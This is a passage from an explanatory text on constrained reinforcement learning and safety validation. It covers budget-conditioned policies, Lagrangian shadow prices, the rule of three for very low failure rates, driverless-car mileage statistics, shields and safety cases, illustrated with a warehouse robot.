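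*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) introduces BCRL, which first ignores reward and learns the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. It then learns to maximise reward using only actions whose lowest expected cost fits the remaining budget.

When outcomes are random, subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs can leave the robot with no action that fits what remains. BCRL therefore tracks the slack, which is the budget minus the lowest expected cost of the chosen action. Suppose the budget is 0.06 and that cost is 0.04, so the slack is 0.02. The next aisle is crowded one time in four, and the lowest expected cost from there is 0.10. If the aisle is empty, it is 0.02. Ignoring discounting, BCRL adds the slack to these costs, which sets the new budget at 0.12 in the crowded aisle and 0.04 in the empty one. These average 0.06, so the original budget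 holds in expectation, even though the robot's budget doubles when the aisle is crowded.

Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with CDT and three other methods that accept different budgets. CAPS switches between several trained policies, while CCAC and LSPC use generative models trained on the logs. The table gives average cost as a multiple of the budget, so a figure above 1 means the method exceeded the budget. The last column gives reward on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns recorded for each task.

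| Method | Cost / budget: Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Cost / budget: Bullet robots (8 tasks) | Cost / budget: simulated driving (9 tasks) | Reward: Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| CAPS | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| CCAC | 3.18 | 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| LSPC | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 0.34 |
| BCRL | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

BCRL averaged less than the budget on all 38 tasks. CDT averaged 1.06, slightly over budget, but it exceeded the budget on 12 of the 21 Safety Gym tasks, by a factor of 2.5 on one of them. CCAC's average of 0.07 in driving was not a success, since its reward there was slightly below zero.

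Even BCRL's figures don't show that it kept to each budget. Each entry is an average over three budgets (20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gym). A policy that used 1.5 times the smallest budget, 0.8 times the middle one and 0.4 times the largest would average 0.9 and count as safe. Exceeding the strictest budget would be a serious fault in a policy meant to adjust to the budget it is given. There is also some doubt about the measure itself, because the formula for normalised cost in the paper's appendix doesn't divide by the budget.

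*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task without retraining. Such a policy receives its remaining budget as an input at every step, but it can respond to exceeding it only in ways it learned in training. Kwon and colleagues add a Lagrange multiplier that continues to adjust after each episode when the policy is in use. A higher multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. Adding it lowered the average cost in all five test environments and the final reward in four. It doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within budget, partly because the policy predicts the cost of only the next step. For example, a robot could accelerate at no immediate cost and be unable to stop two seconds later.

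For now, an operator can use a budget-conditioned policy to sketch a reward–cost frontier, but should measure the policy's cost at each budget instead of assuming it matches the input.

### Reading a price from training

The multiplier that a Lagrangian method produces during training is a poor substitute for the reward–cost frontier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows a simulated four-legged robot whose cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. The usual update raises the multiplier as long as cost is over the budget, so the multiplier peaks when cost falls back to the budget. An engineer who stops training as soon as the robot complies will therefore read the multiplier near its highest point and overstate the shadow price.

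Stooke and colleagues reduced the swings by making the multiplier respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposed another controller for the same problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the oscillations "intrinsic" to traditional methods of this kind. Averaging the multiplier over many late rounds helps, but Stooke and colleagues point out that each round only partly optimises the policy, so the multiplier may drift from its optimum even if it starts there.

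The multiplier also depends on the reward's units. If an engineer gives the robot a tenth of a point per delivery, the multiplier at 0.06 is 15 instead of 150. Many training rewards have no natural unit. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' humanoid tasks, the reward is forward speed plus a constant, minus a penalty for effort, and a multiplier in those units would mean nothing to a safety inspector. Measuring deliveries at two neighbouring budgets and dividing the difference by the difference in collisions gives her a shadow price she can use, in deliveries per collision.

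### Who draws the curve

A measured frontier shows what one algorithm achieved, and a better algorithm might achieve much more. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one training setting that limits how far the policy can change per update, and the rewards of three constrained algorithms on a box-pushing task rose from 25–34 to about 81. A frontier drawn with the old setting would have greatly understated what the robot could do within its budget.

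Even a shadow price of zero can depend on the algorithm. In a task where a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, the standard algorithm PPO stayed within the cost limit of 25 without any constraint, but only because it had not learned to move well enough to exceed it. The limit's shadow price therefore appeared to be zero. Another unconstrained algorithm, SAC, exceeded the limit. With constraints, the SAC version earned a reward of 4,988 and the PPO version 2,719.

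A better algorithm raises the reward–cost frontier but can make its slope steeper or shallower, so the true shadow price is not necessarily lower than the measured one.

This gives the developer a good deal of influence. If the warehouse robot's developer leaves out the medium policy, the frontier becomes a single straight line from the slow policy to the fast one, with a shadow price of about 42 deliveries per collision. Cutting collisions from 0.50 to 0.10 per shift then appears to require giving up 17 deliveries instead of eight, and a decision-maker may well choose a looser limit. The developer could get the same effect less visibly by spending months tuning the robot for loose budgets and only a weekend tuning it for strict ones.

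Omissions would matter just as much with real data. Brahmanage and Kumar tested ship-steering policies in a simulator built from about two years of tracking records from the Singapore Strait. The recorded captains came too close to another ship in 30% of cases and always reached their goal. BCRL came too close in 26% of cases and reached the goal in 88%, so success fell by three percentage points for each point fewer close encounters. LSPC came too close in 17% of cases and reached the goal in only 23%. Without the BCRL result, a reader would conclude that even the first four-point reduction in close encounters lowers success by about six points per point.

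An independent engineer can sometimes show that a published frontier is too low by finding one policy that lies clearly above it, without redrawing the whole curve. The developer should also disclose how many policies it trained at each budget and how much tuning each received.

### A public budget with its prices attached

A government can derive a budget from explicit prices, as Great Britain's did with its reliability standard for electricity. The standard is a loss of load expectation of three hours a year, meaning supply should fall short of demand for no more than three hours in an average year. A shortfall need not cause blackouts, because the system operator can first take emergency measures such as lowering the voltage.

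The government worked out the figure in 2013 from two estimates. New generating capacity cost about £47,000 per megawatt per year. Electricity that customers wanted but didn't get, the "value of lost load", was worth about £17,000 per megawatt-hour, based on a survey of the compensation that households and small businesses would want. An extra megawatt of capacity supplies one more megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage, so it is worth paying for until

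hours of shortage per year = £47,000 / £17,000 ≈ 2.8,

which the government rounded to three. In the language of frontiers, it chose a price and then found the budget at which the slope equals that price.

Someone who disagrees can change one input and recalculate the standard. If lost electricity were worth £10,000 per megawatt-hour, the standard would be 4.7 hours, and at £30,000 it would be 1.6 hours. The published limit is still a cap, so it doesn't change every time the cost of a power station does.

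The warehouse operator could follow the same procedure, although pricing injuries is more contentious than pricing power cuts. Because of the kink at 0.10, the limit is less sensitive to the chosen price than the electricity standard is. At £1 per delivery, any price between £20 and £150 per collision leads to a limit of 0.10. The earlier estimate of £68 is well inside that range, but a disproportion factor of 3 takes it above £150 and lowers the limit to 0.02. The people in the meeting therefore don't need to settle whether a collision costs £60 or £80, only whether the factor should apply.

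### One page for the decision-maker

Whoever sets the limit will probably not read a technical report, but the essentials fit on one page. For the warehouse, it would contain the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| What counts | Every contact between the robot and a person or object, per eight-hour shift, as recorded by the bumper sensor |
| The options | 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10 collisions per shift, which means 15, 44 or 73 a year and 40, 46 or 52 deliveries per shift, each with its range over repeated training runs |
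| The price of changing the limit | From 0.06, tightening loses 150 deliveries per collision avoided. Loosening gains 150 per extra collision up to 0.10, and only 20 after that |
| What is out of reach | No current policy has fewer than 0.02 collisions per shift, with the developer's estimate of what a safer one would cost |
| Who bears the risk | The number of workers on the floor, and which teams work the shifts when the robot runs at medium speed |
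| How the developer drew the frontier | Policies trained, runs and tuning time at each budget, and the name of the outside engineer who tried to beat the results |
| The decision | The limit, who chose it, the reason, and what would reopen the question |

The operator will be most tempted to be vague about the reason for the limit. "A balance between safety and productivity" would fit any limit from 0.02 to 0.50. If the operator instead wrote "The workers asked for 0.02, the manager asked for 0.10, and they met halfway", an injured worker could at least learn how her employer arrived at the number.

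## Testing whether a system meets a very low failure target

After choosing a limit and writing down the reason, the operator has to show that the robot meets the limit. A few weeks of testing can show whether it stays within 0.06 collisions per shift. No test could finish in time to verify the failure rates that engineers demand of aircraft controls, so the operator would need other kinds of evidence, each of which depends on an assumption that the test record can't confirm.

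### Fifty clean shifts

Suppose the robot works n shifts without a collision. If it averages d collisions per shift and they happen independently, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−n·d). The tester looks for the highest rate that could plausibly produce that record, and by convention draws the line at a chance of 5%:

e^(−n·d) = 0.05, so n·d ≈ 3 and d ≈ 3/n.

After 50 shifts without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/50 = 0.06 collisions per shift, with 95% confidence. A robot with a rate above 0.06 would pass this test less than 5% of the time. But a robot that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the robot was to be safe before the test.

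Belzner and Wirsing calculate that second kind of probability. They start by treating every possible share of clean episodes as equally likely, then update this belief as results come in. If all n episodes are clean, the probability that the true share is at least 94% is 1 − 0.94^(n+1), which reaches 95% after 48 episodes. The two methods nearly agree here because the starting belief counts only slightly in the robot's favor.

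A test that allows no collisions often fails robots that are well within the budget. The slow policy averages 0.02 collisions per shift, a third of the budget, but completes 50 shifts without a collision only about 37% of the time (e^(−1)). A longer test that allows a few collisions would pass it more often. Each test in the table passes a robot with a rate of exactly 0.06 no more than about 5% of the time.

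| Collisions allowed | Shifts needed | Chance that the slow policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 37% |
| 2 | 105 | 65% |
| 4 | 153 | 81% |
| 9 | 262 | 96% |

The operator has to choose the test in advance. If the operator repeats the 50-shift test each time the robot fails it, a robot with a rate of 0.06 has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

The test is also weaker when collisions cluster in a few shifts. A robot that has ten collisions in 1.2% of its shifts, and none in the rest, averages 0.12 per shift, twice the budget, but passes the 50-shift test about 55% of the time. To guard against this, the warehouse's one-sentence budget also limits shifts with more than one collision to one in 500. Checking that limit would take about 1,500 shifts, none with more than one collision.

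### Why testing fails at very low rates

The same rule gives the amount of failure-free running needed for other targets. The last column assumes a fleet of 200 identical robots, each working two eight-hour shifts a day.

| Target | Clean running needed | One robot running non-stop | Fleet of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 collisions per shift | 50 shifts | 17 days | Less than a day |
| 0.008 collisions per shift | 375 shifts | 125 days | About a day |
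| 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour | 3 million hours | 340 years | 2.6 years |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years | 2,600 years |

If one collision in 1,000 causes a serious injury, the second and third rows express the same target, and counting collisions instead of injuries makes the test 1,000 times shorter. The operator based that one-in-1,000 estimate on three injuries.

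Two papers from 1993 explain why this arithmetic also applies to software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

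Developers usually fix software as they test it, so they might try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

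Testing faster than real time helps mainly with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a tester can check one input in a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing, according to Butler and Finelli. A system that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight controller or a driving robot might, still needs over a million years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record predicts about the future. If the tester knows nothing else about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

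t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A tester must already have observed a billion hours without a failure for the program to have a 50% chance of running a billion more.

A tester who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident in it after the same test. In the simplest version of the model, prior belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, so b + t₀ replaces t₀. For an even chance of a million more failure-free hours after only 1,000 in testing, b must be 999,000, which means nearly all the confidence comes from before the test.

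Littlewood and Strigini also show how debugging slows down. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

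According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, the most demanding level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar statistics to road vehicles. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

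| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet's rate is no higher than the human rate, after a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimate of the fleet's rate is within 20% of the truth | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The fleet is better than human drivers, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

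The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The mileage in the last row is also enough to give a fleet that is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. A fleet only 5% better would need 215 billion miles.

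The amount of testing needed also depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components. At that level, the 275 million miles fall to about 64 million, and the warehouse robot needs only 12 clean shifts. But a robot that just exceeded the budget would pass this shorter test about half the time.

### What the driverless record settles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, close to the 275 million in the table. It drove them while running a public taxi service rather than in tests before release, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence.

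Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the differences and percentages in the second column. The other figures are calculated from these, and the ranges in the last column are 95% intervals that assume the human rate is known exactly.

| Crash outcome | Fewer crashes than human drivers | Implied crashes, human drivers and Waymo | Reduction, allowing for chance |
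|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 55 (95%) | 58 and 3 | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 357 (82%) | 435 and 78 | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury | 841 (82%) | 1,026 and 185 | 79% to 84% |

Chance can't plausibly explain these differences. Recording problems affect all such comparisons, so an error in the human benchmark could explain part of the differences, but the benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to explain all of the difference in those crashes. The data therefore show that Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the roads where it operates. Analysts have pointed out that these are only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

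Waymo produced this analysis itself, although Quartz reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made an independent comparison covering about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin. Austin probably contributed few of those miles, so its result may be due to chance. The institute counted a different kind of crash over an earlier period, so its smaller overall reduction doesn't contradict Waymo's figures.

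The record doesn't show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo (2026) counts fatal and serious injuries together, and its three crashes in that category can't support a separate estimate for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human rate, a fleet would need about 435 million miles if it had one death and about 578 million if it had two.

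Those distances are now within reach. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would pass 578 million around the end of 2027. If its true death rate is 80% below the human rate, it has about an 87% chance of no more than two deaths by then. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles applies to a fleet that is only slightly better than human drivers. The human death rate also changes. In the US it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a fleet that beats an old benchmark may not beat the current one.

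### Credit for earlier evidence

An operator that can't wait for millions of hours without a serious injury may have other reasons to trust the robot, such as the record of a similar model. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers including Littlewood and Strigini developed after their 1993 paper, combines such reasons with test results. The operator only has to state one belief, for example that it is 90% confident the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief.

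Let θ be the operator's confidence before the test that the rate is at most ε, and let p be a higher rate that the robot must not exceed. The most pessimistic case is that the rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or just above p. After n clean hours, the operator's confidence that the robot meets the target is

θ·e^(−ε·n) / (θ·e^(−ε·n) + (1 − θ)·e^(−p·n)).

With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁷ and p = 10⁻⁶, this reaches 95% after about 830,000 hours instead of 3 million. With θ = 0.5, it takes about 3.3 million hours, so a belief held with only 50% confidence does not shorten the test.

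The 90% is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses and the tester knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would therefore need eight earlier robots, each already shown to meet the 10⁻⁷ rate, to claim 90% for the ninth. The developer would also have to show that the ninth is similar enough to the other eight to be counted with them, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

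### Simulating rare events and extrapolating from near misses

A simulator can make rare dangers common if the tester then applies the same correction as for the kneeling worker. In its general form, the correction is

estimated collision rate = average over test runs of (collisions × probability of the run in reality / probability of the run in the test).

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous moves around the vehicle under test, and left uneventful moments out of the training data so that the cars learned when such a move mattered. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If a warehouse simulator achieved the larger speedup, testing for a target of 10⁻⁹ would take 30,000 hours instead of 3 billion, and ten simulators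 could finish in about four months. With the smaller speedup, the test would still take 3 million hours.

A failure rate estimated in simulation relies on the simulator correctly reproducing how often each situation arises and how the robot responds to it. If workers kneel in the robot's path ten times as often as they do in the simulator, the estimate for those collisions is ten times too low. If the simulator leaves out kneeling workers, the estimate omits those collisions however long the simulation runs.

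Extrapolating from near misses needs no simulator. Suppose that in a 100,000-hour test the robot never touches a worker, but passes within 40 centimetres of one on 1,000 occasions, within 30 centimetres on 100 and within 20 centimetres on ten. The count falls by a factor of ten for every ten centimetres closer, so extending the trend gives one pass within ten centimetres and 0.1 contacts per 100,000 hours, or one contact per million hours.

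Extrapolating from near misses to collisions works only if the trend continues to zero. It may if collisions are near misses that went slightly worse, but the extrapolation leaves out collisions with people the robot fails to detect.

### Limits that training can't enforce

As with the SIL 2 budget, the Lagrange multiplier doesn't increase if training produces no accidents. Under a limit of 10⁻⁹ serious injuries per hour, a robot with 100 times the allowed injury rate would cause none in about 92% of training runs of 100,000 simulated shifts. Raising the multiplier by hand doesn't help, because it scales the algorithm's cost estimates, which stay near zero when the data contain no injuries.

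The designer therefore needs a more frequent training signal, such as near misses or deliberately dangerous simulations, or a safeguard that doesn't have to learn from accidents. One such safeguard is a shield, a program that checks each action the learned policy proposes and replaces any it can't show to be safe.

Yao Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the idea with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. If the train is at position x, moving at speed v and able to brake at a rate B, it can stop in time as long as

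x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The shield lets the policy accelerate only if the train could still stop before e after one more control cycle. Otherwise the shield applies the brakes. A mathematical proof shows that under this rule the train never passes e, whatever action the policy outputs, even at speeds and positions that no test has covered.

When some quantities, such as the slope of the track, are unknown at first, the shield starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as it takes measurements. Measurements contain errors, so each new estimate has a small chance of being wrong, and the shield subtracts that chance from a safety budget for the episode. Yao Feng and colleagues prove that an episode with a budget of ε is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε, if the real environment fits their model.

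They tested this on four simulated problems. In one, an aircraft had to avoid another that entered its airspace, and the budget was 10⁻⁷ per episode. Without a shield, the learned policy crashed an average of 987 times during training and 25 times in later testing. With the shield, it never crashed and earned almost the same reward.

The figure of 10⁻⁷ depends on the proof because the clean record is too short to support it. The training run lasted 400,000 steps in episodes of at most 40 steps, so it included at least 10,000 episodes. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean episodes give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate per episode, which is 3,000 times the budget. Testing alone would have required 30 million clean episodes. A simulated study that set a budget of 10⁻⁹ and had no crashes would depend even more on its proof, because testing alone would require 3 billion clean episodes.

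A proof applies only when its model's assumptions are true. The train's brakes must work at least as well as the model assumes, and the measurement errors must follow the assumed pattern. If wet leaves make the braking assumption false on one trip in 1,000, the proof covers only the other 999 and can't support a claim that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof can contain mistakes. If someone finds one, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

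### After an update

The statistics assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Strigini makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation. This assumption often fails for learned systems. Waymo's 270 million miles span several years, and its software will have changed many times in that period.

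Suppose the operator of 200 robots retrains the policy every month, so each version runs for about 96,000 hours across the fleet. If no robot seriously injures anyone in that time, the upper limit on that version's rate is 3/96,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour. This is about 30 times the target of 10⁻⁶. Even if the fleet ran for decades without a serious injury, no version's own record would be enough to show that it met the target.

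Operators would like to pool the records of successive versions. This is reasonable if each update is at least as safe as the last, but a clean record for the old version can't show that. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the system becomes. In conventional engineering, a designer can often replace one weak part, test the new part separately and leave the rest alone. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation, so the operator has no separate part to test.

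A change in the environment has the same effect, even if nobody touches the software. If the robot had years of good results before everyone in the warehouse started wearing reflective vests, those results would accurately describe its performance under the old conditions, but not necessarily under the new ones.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case lets a reviewer see which assumptions connect the evidence to the claim. The table outlines one for a warehouse robot that runs the medium policy with a separate emergency stop. The claim is that there will be at most 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour.

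| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy heads for a collision at most 0.16 times per shift | 50 emergency stops or collisions in 500 shifts | Retraining, or a new warehouse layout |
| The stop prevents at least 95% of those collisions | It prevents all 60 in a staged test | The staged collisions differ from the ones the policy causes |
| At most one collision in 1,000 causes a serious injury | Injury records for robots of similar weight and speed | A heavier load, or a faster robot |

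The rule of three also applies to the staged test, where 60 successes without a failure give an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the share of collisions that the stop misses. If the operator has 95% confidence in each of the argument's three steps, its confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%.

The table also shows which evidence to revisit when something changes. If the operator doubles the robot's load, the reviewer can see that the injury estimate needs new evidence and that the 60 staged stops may need repeating, because a heavier robot takes longer to stop. The reviewer could not tell this from a single claim of "10⁻⁶ per hour".

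A safety case can still be a well-organised collection of weak evidence. The developer usually writes it and has an incentive to choose favourable assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people who claim very high reliability often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. Even when Littlewood and Strigini rigorously combined a good development record with a long test without failures, their confidence didn't rise dramatically. Reviewers should therefore be suspicious of a case that combines several modest pieces of evidence to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

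Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. In the meantime, a safety case can specify how fast a fleet may grow. After n hours without a serious injury, the upper limit on the rate is 3/n per hour. If the true rate is within that limit, the fleet would cause at most one serious injury on average over the next n/3 hours. An operator with 96,000 such hours could therefore run the same version for another 32,000 hours, which would take its 200 robots ten days, and then review the record before continuing.
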